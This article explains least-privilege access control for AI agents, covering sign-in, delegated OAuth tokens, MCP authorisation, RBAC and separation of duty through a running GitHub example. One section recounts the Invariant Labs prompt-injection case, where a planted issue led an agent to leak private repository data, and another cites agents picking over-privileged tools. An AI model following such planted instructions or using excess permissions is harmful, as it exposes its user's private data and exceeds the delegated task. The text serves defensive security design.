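# Access control for least-privilege AI agents: sign-in, roles, permission requests and policy suggestions

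## What does least privilege mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. To work with a company's systems, it needs permissions. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading the files in a code repository. Access control is the part of computer security that governs who holds which permissions. One of its main principles is least privilege, the principle that a person or program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. An agent can misuse any extra permissions by mistake, because somebody has manipulated it, or by its own choice.

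A company has four main ways to keep an agent near this minimum. It can have the agent sign in through a central service, so that other systems can identify the agent and whoever it is acting for. It can assign the agent roles, which are named sets of permissions. It can let the agent request access it lacks. It can also review the actions it has blocked to find where its rules are wrong.

### Maya's token

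Maya is an engineer whose company keeps its source code on GitHub. Her coding agent reaches GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to discover and call tools. First she asks the agent to summarise the open issues in one repository, which are the bug reports and requests people have filed there. Then she asks it to fix a failing build, which means changing the code until it compiles and passes its tests again.

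*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) examines how much access an agent in this position has. Suppose Maya connects it with a classic personal access token, a long-lived credential that she generates in her GitHub account, and gives the token the "repo" scope. A scope is a label in a token that specifies what kind of access the token grants. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository Maya can reach. Summarising the issues requires only two read-only tools on one repository.

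Maya could have ended up here without being careless, since GitHub's own installation notes for its MCP server list the repo scope under "Minimum scopes". The scope was already coarse before AI agents came into use. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) found that outside build services could request read-only access to code on rival hosts, but on GitHub they could only request repo, which opened all of a user's public and private repositories.

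### One tool call, from proposal to resource

When Maya asks for her summary, the application running the model gives the model a list of tool descriptions. The model produces short structured text that names a tool (list issues) and its arguments (this repository). This text is only a proposal until the application passes it to the MCP server, which attaches Maya's token and sends a request to GitHub.

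GitHub now makes two checks. Authentication establishes who is making the request. Because the token is Maya's, GitHub treats the request as hers, whatever software sent it. Authorisation establishes whether that principal (any person, agent or service whose authority a system can identify, limit and record) may take this action on this resource. GitHub decides this by comparing the request with its policy, the rules on who may do what. If the policy allows the call, GitHub returns the issues, and their text goes into the model's context, where it influences the next proposal.

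The enforcement point is the component that makes this comparison and allows or refuses the action. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the check belongs at each tool call, because a valid credential is little evidence that the action serves the task the user delegated.

GitHub's enforcement point is its API, where a check stops calls the token doesn't allow. Hiding tools from an agent can be mistaken for enforcement, but it only shortens the list of tools, which is still useful. According to GitHub (2026), the MCP server reads the scopes of a classic token at startup and hides the tools those scopes don't cover. With a fine-grained token, which its owner can limit to named repositories and operations, the server shows every tool and relies on the API to refuse calls.

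An agent's permissions must be enforced outside the model, not left to the model's own judgement. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probabilistic check that correctly denies 99% of unauthorised requests still allows the other 1%, which an attacker can exploit, and that nobody can prove a language model will always follow a policy.

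### Two principles and a confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since an accident or error can only harm what the program can touch. They also noted that investigators have fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

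The same paper lists complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. It urges caution about systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority behind that approval may have changed.

GitHub checks every call Maya's agent makes, so her set-up has mediation on GitHub's side, but it doesn't have least privilege. The checks do little to limit the agent because its token passes nearly all of them.

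*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can go wrong when every access check passes. Engineers at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, licensed a compiler (a program that translates source code) to write files in a system directory so that it could collect usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the billing records were lost.

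Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence from the engineers, and could not indicate which one it was using for which file. He thought that lists of who may access what could not fix this. He proposed using capabilities, references that each identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user could then have passed on only rights the user already had.

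A language model with tools is in much the same position as that compiler. It acts with its user's authority, but anyone whose text it reads can give it instructions. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads to divert it from its user's purpose. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content causes the agent to misuse the user's authority.

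### The GitHub injection case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes such an attack on a set-up much like Maya's. The researchers created a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, so they filed one containing instructions for any agent that read it. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the public repository's open issues.

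While working through the list, the agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It read the private repositories and then opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public one. The pull request, which anyone could read, included the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Nobody lost real data, and Invariant Labs sells tools against this sort of attack, so the post is partly an advertisement. But accepting its explanation of the mechanism requires little trust in the company. Each call carried a valid token with sufficient permission, and Invariant Labs says the fault was not in the code of GitHub's server. The application asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers observe that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching.

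The attack would have failed with the token that Parkinson and colleagues say was required, a fine-grained one limited to read access on that single repository. The agent could not have read the private repositories or opened the pull request, and either restriction alone would have kept the salary private.

Two other remedies leave the token's access broad. Invariant Labs propose a rule, enforced by their own product, that limits an agent to one repository per session. GitHub (2025) added an optional "Lockdown mode" for public repositories, which withholds content written by people without push access (the right to change the code). The agent then no longer sees the planted issue, but it also misses genuine bug reports from outsiders, which may be much of what Maya wanted summarised.

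### Why a fixed allocation fits badly

The narrow token is enough for Maya's first request only. Her second, to fix the build, needs write access to the code, and the task after that may involve another repository. If she gave the agent enough access for everything she might ask of it, she would be repeating the choice that left her with the classic token.

Ordinary software mostly avoids this problem. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps, which developers build for a fixed set of tasks. The developer can state the required permissions at installation, and a reviewer can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent works from a request in ordinary language instead of a fixed program. In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open issue 745, write in its comment box, and access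 nothing else, and nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request.

If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write. Clearing its context and working out a new policy is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. The alternative is to change its permissions while text from strangers is still in the context, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider doing this securely an open problem.

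An agent may also find that it needs more access in the middle of a task. When summarising one issue, for example, it may see that the issue depends on another and read that too, which most users would appreciate. This resembles a prompt injection, because text inside an issue has changed what the agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two by where the instruction came from and how far it moves the task. A permission set fixed in advance records neither, so loosening it enough to allow useful detours also leaves room for harmful ones.

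### How common excess permissions are

Excess permissions were ordinary long before agents arrived, but the figures that people quote for them measure rather different things.

The most striking figure, that 99.8% of GitHub workflows are over-privileged, measures how rarely people change a default. (A workflow is a file of automated jobs, such as building and testing, that GitHub runs when the code changes.) Koishybayev and colleagues collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories, found through activity between 2019 and July 2021. They did not compare the permissions each workflow held with those it used. GitHub at the time gave every workflow write access unless its author said otherwise, and only about 900 workflows, or 0.2%, contained a permissions setting.

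GitHub (2023) has since made the workflow token read-only by default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts, but left existing ones unchanged. Authors still seldom state what access their workflows need. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) reports that 71.2% of the workflows it covers omit the permissions setting. This percentage is not a rate of over-privilege either, because how many of those workflows have excess write access depends on each repository's default.

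*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) comes closer to measuring real excess. A workflow job consists of steps, often written by third parties, and all steps in a job share its permissions. In one of the paper's examples, a step that lists changed files only needs to read pull requests. It can also approve them, because a later step posts comments and the permission for that also allows approval. The paper examined 12,915 jobs in 500 workflows from the most popular repositories, which are probably better maintained than most, and classed 46.3% of the jobs as over-privileged in this sense.

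Another common figure is that identities in cloud systems use only 1% of the permissions they hold. Parkinson and colleagues attribute it to an unnamed vendor, but the source they cite is a March 2023 Microsoft blog post announcing features of Microsoft's own identity product. The figure warrants some caution because it comes from a company selling a product in this area. Some unused permissions are also still needed for rare emergencies.

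People leave most of their excess permissions unused, which is one reason organisations have tolerated the excess. Agents may use more of theirs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have sufficed. Six of the agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, so it seems unsafe to assume that agents won't use permissions they don't need.

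### Two errors, and a loop

Any scheme for limiting an agent can grant a permission the task does not need (an over-grant) or withhold one it does need (an under-grant). Maya's classic token is a large over-grant for the summary, while the read-only token that would have stopped the attack is an under-grant for the build.

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mechanism that wrongly refuses access fails safely and is soon noticed, while one that wrongly allows access may go unnoticed in normal use. Administrators therefore hear complaints when they grant too little access, but none when they grant too much until an attack happens, so the everyday pressure on them is to grant more. A scheme's record against attacks also means little without its record on legitimate work, since a system that refuses everything blocks every attack.

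The four mechanisms are meant to limit both errors by working as a loop. Maya's agent signs in through the company's identity provider, the service that confirms principals' identities to other applications, and receives a short-lived token showing that it is acting for her. An enforcement point checks each call against the agent's role, which for now allows it to read issues in one repository, so the calls needed for the summary are allowed. When Maya asks for the build fix, the enforcement point blocks the agent's attempt to change the code, and the agent requests write access to that repository. A person or a rule must then decide whether to grant it, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them with little scrutiny. If the request is approved, the agent gets a lease, a grant that ends automatically after a set time or when the task is done.

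The refusal stays in the denial log, the record of requests the enforcement point turned down. If build fixes across the company keep meeting the same refusal, software can generate a policy suggestion, which the owner of the rules can accept or reject. Accepted changes apply to the agent's next task. A loop that learned only from refusals would add permissions but never remove them, because excess permissions don't cause refusals. The version by Parkinson and colleagues therefore proposes adding permissions that tasks repeatedly need and removing those that go unused over a review period.

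## How should an agent sign in?

The loop begins with sign-in. The agent skips this step when it uses Maya's classic token, so GitHub can't tell its requests from hers. Companies dealt with a similar problem for people through single sign-on (SSO), in which a person signs in once at the identity provider and other applications accept that sign-in. SSO is the obvious thing to reuse for agents, although its designers assumed a person at a keyboard.

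### Single sign-on for a person

Two protocols do most of this work, OpenID Connect and the older SAML. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access to an account through tokens, so that the user needn't hand over a password. Suppose the company's builds run on a separate build service, and Maya opens it in her browser to find out why one failed. With OpenID Connect, this happens:

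1. The build service finds no session for her, so it redirects her browser to the identity provider, along with its own identifier and a random value.
2. The identity provider asks Maya for her password and a second factor, such as a prompt on her phone.
3. It sends her browser back to the build service with a one-time code.
4. The build service exchanges the code, over a direct connection, for an ID token. This is a short signed document containing Maya's identifier, the identity provider's, the application it is meant for, an expiry time and the random value from step 1.
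5. The build service checks the signature and each of those fields, then starts a session, usually by storing a cookie in her browser.

SAML achieves the same result with a signed XML document, which Maya's browser carries from the identity provider to the application. If she opens GitHub next, the identity provider reads the cookie it set in her browser and confirms her identity again without asking for a password.

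An ID token only establishes who signed in. To call another application's API, software needs an access token, which an authorisation server issues on that application's behalf. Companies often use one product to issue both tokens, so people tend to confuse them. The difference matters for agents because they call APIs throughout the day and rarely use a sign-in page.

### Where an agent doesn't fit

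After Maya signs in, the build service treats every click as her decision, which is reasonable while she is the one clicking. Once an agent has the session, one sentence from her may lead to hundreds of calls that she never sees. Her phone prompt only confirmed that she was present at nine o'clock, so it can't show whether she approved a call at half past eleven.

A user's session also stays open after she stops paying attention to it. Applications keep people signed in for hours or days, and OAuth refresh tokens let software obtain new access tokens without another sign-in. This does limited harm when only a person uses the session, because it is mostly idle until she comes back. An agent can keep using the session until it expires, even after she has gone home.

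SSO also lets a person sign in once and open many applications without retyping a password. An agent that controls Maya's browser has the identity provider's cookie, so it can open the payroll system as easily as the build service. This gives the agent more access than it needs, because it can use every application she can reach.

An agent can't normally answer a phone prompt, so developers look for a way round the sign-in. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a long-lived key or token is often the fastest way to get an agent working, and people leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

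### Borrowed session, own account or delegation

A company can let the agent borrow Maya's session or credentials. The company doesn't have to build anything, which explains why NIST finds the practice already common. The agent can then do whatever Maya can, and each application records its actions as hers. A coding agent that runs under her operating-system account on her laptop has more access than a browser session would give it, because it can also read the credentials in her local files. NIST suggests running such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment such as a tightly controlled container, which limits what the agent can access even under her account.

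Alternatively, the agent can have its own account. The logs then distinguish its actions from Maya's, and an administrator can disable it without locking her out. But the account needs enough access for everybody who uses the agent. An engineer who can't open a repository could ask the agent to read it for him, making the agent a confused deputy. GitHub's log would show that the agent read the repository, but not who asked it to.

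With delegation, the agent acts for Maya under its own name, using a token that identifies them both, so the application can consider both identities when deciding whether to allow a call. (How to combine her permissions with the agent's is a question for roles and rules.) This seems clearly the best of the three options for work that a person has asked for, but it takes the most effort to implement because every application along the way has to handle two identities instead of one.

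Microsoft's guidance on agent identity describes teams that consistently fail to work out whether an agent is acting under its own identity, a user's delegated access, or some mixture. The problem shows up after an incident, when the logs contain the tool calls but nobody can establish who authorised them. Microsoft sells identity software, but the problem it describes doesn't depend on its product.

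### A token with Maya as subject and the agent as actor

The standard way to obtain a delegated token is OAuth Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8693 in 2020. When Maya signs in to the agent's application through SSO, the application receives a token that identifies her. The agent sends the authorisation server her token as the "subject token" and its own credential as the "actor token", and specifies which application it needs to call and with what scope. The server verifies both tokens and, if its policy lets this agent act for Maya, issues a new one.

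For the summary of open issues, the new token might contain these fields. The values are made up, but the field names are standard.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iss | the company's authorisation server | who issued the token |
| sub | maya | the subject, whose authority the agent is using |
| act | sub: coding-agent | the actor, which is making the request |
| aud | the company's GitHub MCP server | the only application that should accept the token |
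| scope | issues:read | the kind of access |
| exp | ten minutes after issue | when the token stops working |

Unlike the classic token, this one identifies both Maya and the agent. It expires within minutes, and a thief couldn't use it to change code.

Token exchange doesn't guarantee any of this, however. RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the server issues a token with Maya as subject and no actor. Every application that receives such a token will treat the agent as Maya, as if it had borrowed her session. So when a supplier advertises support for token exchange, it still matters whether the token includes the act field and whether the receiving application reads and records it. The standard also defines a may_act field, which can list in Maya's own token who may act for her. An authorisation server can use this to reject an agent nobody has approved.

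The scope "issues:read" is also a weak point because it does not confine the agent to one repository. NIST notes that worries about coarse scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets software describe the access it is requesting in more detail, but the extension only works with applications that support it.

### How MCP uses OAuth

The token in the table is for an MCP server because the agent sends its calls there. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as MCP's primary method for authorising agents' access. It also notes that MCP follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, a stricter, tidier revision of the older standard.

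Since its June 2025 version, the MCP specification has treated a remote MCP server as an ordinary OAuth-protected application. When the agent's application first calls without a token, the server refuses and returns an address where the application can find the right authorisation server. The application sends Maya to the authorisation server to sign in and consent, and requests a token for that MCP server only. The MCP server must reject tokens intended for any other service. It must not forward the agent's token to GitHub, and has to obtain a separate one instead. Without these rules, a malicious or careless server could take a token that Maya granted for one service and use it at another.

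MCP still leaves two gaps, because authorisation is optional and the rules for remote servers don't apply to a server that runs on the user's own machine. A local server usually takes its credentials from the local environment, which is how a classic token ended up in Maya's configuration file.

The other gap is the separate token for GitHub. Suppose the company's MCP server receives a delegated token with Maya as subject and the agent as actor, then calls GitHub through one service account that all employees share. The MCP server could still enforce limits on Maya's agent, but GitHub would check the service account's permissions and record its name. For delegation to work, it has to extend to the application that holds the data.

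### Letting the identity provider govern connections

In the ordinary MCP flow, Maya herself approves her agent's connection to the build service by clicking "Allow" on a consent screen, and her employer may never find out. The identity provider records her sign-ins to both applications but not the connection between them, so the security team can't easily list such connections or cut one off.

The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant moves that decision to the company. Okta, an identity provider, promotes it under the name Cross App Access. It relies on the fact that both applications already trust the same identity provider for sign-in:

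1. Maya signs in to the agent's application through SSO, and the application receives her ID token.
2. The application sends the ID token to the identity provider and asks to connect to the build service on her behalf.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy on whether this application may connect to the build service for this user. If so, it issues a short-lived signed grant, addressed to the build service's authorisation server.
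4. The agent's application presents the grant there. The authorisation server checks the identity provider's signature, as it would at sign-in, and issues an access token.

Maya sees no consent screen for the build service, and an administrator can block the connection for everyone in one place. A company could allow its coding agent to connect to the build service but not to payroll, regardless of what Maya would have approved. The build service still controls what its token allows.

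Taking Maya out of the decision removes the consent screen, which was one of her few chances to notice an agent asking for something odd. People click through these screens, so the loss may be small. But a mistake in the central policy now affects every employee at once, and the identity provider becomes an even better target for attackers.

Adoption limits the grant's use in practice, because the identity provider, the agent's application and the build service must all implement it. The MCP project added it as an optional extension in November 2025. In August 2026, NIST still classed it as an emerging standard, unlike OAuth 2.0. Until all its applications support the grant, a company will probably use it for some connections and consent screens for the rest.

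### Agents with no user behind them

Some agents don't act for a particular person. Maya's company might run one every night to label new issues, without anyone requesting it. A delegated token for this agent would have no subject, and naming the engineer who set it up would be another case of a borrowed session. The agent needs its own identity, and the difficulty is proving that identity without storing a password that others could find.

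SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving identities to workloads (running pieces of software). Booth and colleagues list it, with its implementation SPIRE, as one way to identify and authenticate agents. A small SPIRE program runs on each machine. When the labelling agent starts and requests an identity, that program checks facts about the agent from the outside, such as its container image and system account. If they match an entry an administrator registered earlier, the agent receives a certificate or signed token with a name like spiffe://company.example/issue-labeller. The credential is short-lived and SPIRE renews it automatically, so no one has to store a permanent secret.

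When an agent acts for a user, the same credential can serve as the actor token, so the two approaches can be combined. But SPIFFE identifies only the software, not the task it is doing. The labelling agent has the same name whether it is reading an honest bug report or following instructions that a stranger planted in one.

### Sub-agents and chains of delegation

Fixing the build is a larger job, and Maya's agent might start a sub-agent to read the build logs while it looks at the code. If the main agent takes the shortcut of sharing its own token, everything the sub-agent does will be logged as the main agent's work, and the sub-agent will be able to change code when it was only supposed to read logs.

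With token exchange, the coding agent can obtain a narrower token for the log reader. Maya remains the subject, the log reader becomes the actor, and the actor field also records the coding agent as the previous actor. An investigator can then trace the chain from the log reader back to Maya. But under RFC 8693, earlier actors are informational only. An application that follows the standard must base its access decision on the subject and the current actor, so it can't refuse the log reader merely because an untrusted agent started it.

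The standard also doesn't require authority to shrink at each step, so the authorisation server's policy has to enforce this. Surapani and colleagues say that in a well-formed system authority only narrows as one principal passes it to another. They warn that sub-agents may come with their own credentials, hidden prompts and separate memories, all of which can let authority drift. They also point out that delegation can branch and merge. If two sub-agents' findings lead a third to edit a file, a nested actor field can record only one of the two delegation chains behind the edit. NIST mentions another specification, Transaction Tokens, which is still in development and is meant to carry a request's context along a delegation chain so that authority narrows on the way.

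### Stolen tokens

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Tokens are easier to steal from agents than from ordinary software, because agents carry them across many tools and write long logs that may contain them. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. In an earlier draft, NIST had warned of continuing weaknesses in how organisations protect, validate and revoke tokens, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*.

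A short life and a single permitted audience limit what a thief can do with a token. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the thief also needs a private key. The agent's application creates a cryptographic key pair, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. The application then uses the private key to sign a new proof for every request, covering the address, method and time. Somebody who copies the token out of a log can't produce that proof, so the server receiving the request refuses it.

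DPoP does not protect against a manipulated agent. In the attack by Invariant Labs, the agent used its own token on its own machine, so with DPoP it would still have signed every harmful request correctly. DPoP also does not help much against an attacker who controls the machine and can use the key there.

Passwords can also leak through the agent. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST points out that a server could use it to ask Maya for her password, and she would then have a borrowed-credential agent without having chosen one. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but this won't stop a dishonest server.

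### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Suppose Maya notices that the agent is editing the wrong repository and presses stop. If the application checks only a token's signature and expiry time, which is fast and common, it can't detect that she has pressed stop. A ten-minute token that the server issued a minute ago will work for nine more minutes, enough for 540 calls at one call a second.

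The application could instead check the token with the authorisation server on every call. Revocation would then take effect almost immediately, but calls would be slower and work would stop whenever the server was down. Alternatively, the identity provider could signal applications when it withdraws access, though they have to listen for the signal. Saltzer and Schroeder's caution about remembering old approvals applies here. A few minutes of stale authority is probably tolerable for reading issues but isn't for deleting a database, so it makes sense to check dangerous operations every time and let harmless ones rely on short expiry.

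Sub-agents make cancelling access harder, because RFC 8693 doesn't link a new token's lifetime to that of the tokens exchanged for it. Cancelling the coding agent's token may therefore leave the log reader running. A company that wants to stop an agent and its sub-agents together has to build that link itself, or make all the tokens expire so quickly that the missing link hardly matters.

Cutting off an agent's access also leaves its work half done. An unfinished change on a separate branch of the code is harmless, but stopping an agent that has moved half of the customer records from one database to another is worse than letting it finish. Microsoft recommends practising the whole procedure before an emergency: disabling the agent, changing its credentials, and undoing or compensating for what it did.

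### When the owner leaves

If Maya resigns, the company disables her account at the identity provider. Her delegated agent can then get no new tokens, and it stops once the existing ones expire. But a nightly agent she set up with its own account keeps running. The remaining staff may not remember what it is for, and they will hesitate to switch it off in case something depends on it.

Shared service accounts make this much worse. If five agents use one account, the company can't disable one of them without disturbing the other four. If the credential leaks, administrators have to change it in five places, so they put it off. Microsoft advises giving each agent its own identity with a named human owner, a written purpose and a procedure for decommissioning it. The company could remove old accounts with SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across applications. Booth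 and colleagues suggest SCIM for agents but note that it doesn't provide authentication or authorisation.

Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don't care*, an opinion piece that promotes an identity product from Curity, raises a serious objection to registering agents like employees. It argues that some agents exist for seconds and start others as they run, so a directory entry for each would create a large number of accounts to review and clean up, including the orphaned accounts that registration was supposed to prevent. The piece recommends giving an agent a token for exactly the action it needs, without a directory entry, and letting the agent disappear afterwards.

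The objection is right about individual runs, but much less convincing about the agent as a product that somebody installed, configured and should answer for. Maya's company can register "coding agent" once, with an owner, and issue a short-lived token for each run and sub-agent. Microsoft recommends nearly this, with a stable identity for the agent and time limits on its access. Without a stable record, the company may not know whom to call when a short-lived agent does something wrong.

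### Records that separate agent from person

When an agent uses Maya's session, GitHub's log attributes the agent's actions to her. If a branch of the code is deleted overnight, the log can't show whether Maya or the agent deleted it. Maya could be blamed for something the agent did while she slept, or she could delete the branch herself and blame the agent. NIST is especially concerned about this in finance and health care, where organisations need non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it.

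A delegated token provides most of the missing evidence, as long as each application logs that evidence. Microsoft says a log entry should contain the agent's identity, its role and effective scope, the resource, the action, the time, the user it acted for, and an identifier that connects the entry to related ones in other systems. Saving only the model's replies isn't enough, because they leave out the tool calls and the access decisions behind them. An agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own records.

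The denial log must also show which refused actions were Maya's and which were her agent's. Otherwise, the company can't sensibly use the log to decide what access agents should have.

### Where standard-setting stands

Most of the pieces above already exist as standards, but no one has yet published an agreed way to combine them for agents. The main public attempt is at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues there asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April.

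The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. The centre has since released a summary of the responses on an online resource hub.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made a separate request for information on agent security as a whole. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues) covers the replies. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) also reviewed the filings and found that companies including Okta and Cloudflare asked for unique agent credentials and revocation at machine speed. It found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of these companies would sell the resulting products, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

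*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post NIST published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its records should be tamper-evident. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles.

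In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" and invited feedback with no closing date. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) NCCoE plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with working examples. For now the principles rest on expert comment and long experience with other software, and nobody has shown by experiment how well a complete system of this kind works with agents.

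### What a verified identity leaves open

In both of Maya's requests, the summary and the build fix, the subject is Maya and the actor is her coding agent. Both identities are genuine each time, and only the scope differs. Verifying the identities, however strictly, can't show the identity provider which scope each task needs.

Flawless sign-in would not have stopped the Invariant Labs attack if the token had still given broad access, because the agent did belong to the owner, who had asked it to look at the issues. A delegated token with the same access would only have made the attack easier to investigate afterwards.

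Microsoft describes how an agent's access tends to widen. A team gives its agent a broad "Reader" role because the job only requires read access. Later the team wants the agent to repair the problems it finds, which requires write access. To keep work going, someone grants more access than the repair needs. This can happen even if the agent has a good identity.

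## How should roles and rules limit an agent?

A delegated token identifies both Maya and her coding agent, but the company still has to decide what they may do. Many companies already decide this for their staff with role-based access control (RBAC), which grants permissions only through roles. When an administrator gives a new engineer the engineer role, the permissions come with it. RBAC is harder to apply to agents because a role normally describes a job, and an agent's job can change every few minutes.

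### The RBAC model

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, set out the basic model while working at NIST. In many systems of the time, whoever controlled a file could decide who else might open it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought this suited companies badly, because the company owns the data and its staff only work with it. A hospital lets a doctor prescribe medicine, for example, but the doctor must not be able to pass that right to a nurse. They proposed three rules:

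1. A principal can act only while it has an active role.
2. The principal must have authorisation for that role.
3. The action must be one that the active role permits.

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, expressed the model in sets and relations. They had human users in mind but noted that the idea extends to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots", so "principal" can replace their "user" here:

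- U, R, P and S are the sets of principals, roles, permissions and sessions.
- UA ⊆ U × R assigns principals to roles. If it contains the pair (coding agent, issue reader), the agent holds that role.
- PA ⊆ P × R assigns permissions to roles.
- Each session s belongs to one principal, user(s), and has a set of active roles, roles(s), drawn from the roles that UA assigns to that principal.

A session has every permission that belongs to at least one of its active roles:

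permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s) }

Suppose the company gives Maya's agent two roles, issue reader and build fixer. For the summary, the agent works in a session where only issue reader is active, so it can't change code even though its other role would allow it. Sandhu and colleagues recommend that people with powerful roles keep them switched off until they need them. In their basic model, the user chooses which roles to activate. That protects a careful person from slips, but an agent manipulated by a planted issue could activate build fixer itself, so something outside the language model has to choose the agent's active roles.

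Fuller role-based models add role hierarchies and constraints. A role hierarchy is a partial order in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. If build fixer sits above code reader, nobody has to list the reading permissions twice. But an agent with the build fixer role also gets any permission an administrator adds to code reader, perhaps for the convenience of human staff. Constraints rule out certain assignments or combinations of roles. NIST reports that Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn published a consolidated model in 2000 and that the American standards bodies adopted it in 2004.

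### Separation of duty

The best-known constraint is separation of duty, which prevents one person from completing a sensitive process alone. Ferraiolo and Kuhn use the example of payments, where one person initiates a payment and another authorises it. A static rule bars anyone assigned the initiator role from also being assigned the authoriser role, so the system only has to check role assignments. A dynamic rule lets the same person hold both roles but not authorise a payment they initiated. This is more flexible, but the system has to record who initiated each payment.

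Code review works the same way. Engineers both write and review changes, so a static rule would be too rigid, and the sensible rule is that nobody approves their own change. Suppose Maya's agent writes the build fix and Maya approves it. A check that compares account names passes because the author is "coding-agent" and the reviewer is "maya", even though Maya is the only person involved.

Sandhu and colleagues warned that separation of duty fails when one individual has two user identifiers. An agent with its own identity gives Maya something close to a second identifier, so the separation-of-duty check has to compare the reviewer with the person the agent was acting for, whom a delegated token records as the subject. If a second agent of Maya's reviews the first one's work, the check has to compare the people both agents were acting for.

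Because Maya didn't write the fix, her review helps catch the agent's mistakes. But it doesn't protect against her own bad idea or bad intentions, and Ferraiolo and Kuhn valued separation of duty mainly for deterring fraud. A company that wants a second human to look at each change should not count Maya as that person.

### Combining the user's permissions with the agent's

When an agent acts for Maya, three conditions should hold for each action:

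- Maya could do it herself. Otherwise, the agent could become a confused deputy for people without access.
- The agent's role includes it. Otherwise, the company could not keep the agent away from things it trusts Maya with.
- The task grant, meaning the permissions somebody has approved for this particular task, includes it. Otherwise, the agent would have the same access for the summary as for the build fix.

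Each condition is necessary, so the agent's effective permissions are the intersection of the three sets:

effective = user's permissions ∩ agent's role ∩ task grant

Without a task grant, only the first two sets apply. The first set doesn't apply to a nightly agent that isn't acting for a user, which is a reason to give that agent a narrower role.

GitHub already applies the first two conditions to GitHub Apps, which have permissions of their own. When an app acts for a user, its token has only the permissions that both the app and the user have. If an app with write access acts for someone who can only read the code, the app can only read it too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds the third condition in general terms, advising security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and whether its task stays within permitted bounds.

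The table works this through for Maya's agent, with an invented shop repository and a payments library that the shop's code uses.

| Permission | Maya | Agent's role | Summary grant | Build-fix grant | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read issues in the shop repository | yes | yes | yes | no | allowed for the summary |
| Read the shop's code and build logs | yes | yes | no | yes | allowed for the build fix |
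| Push to a new branch of the shop's code | yes | yes | no | yes | allowed for the build fix |
| Merge into the shop's main branch | yes | no | no | yes | refused for both |
| Read the payments library | no | yes | no | yes | refused for both |

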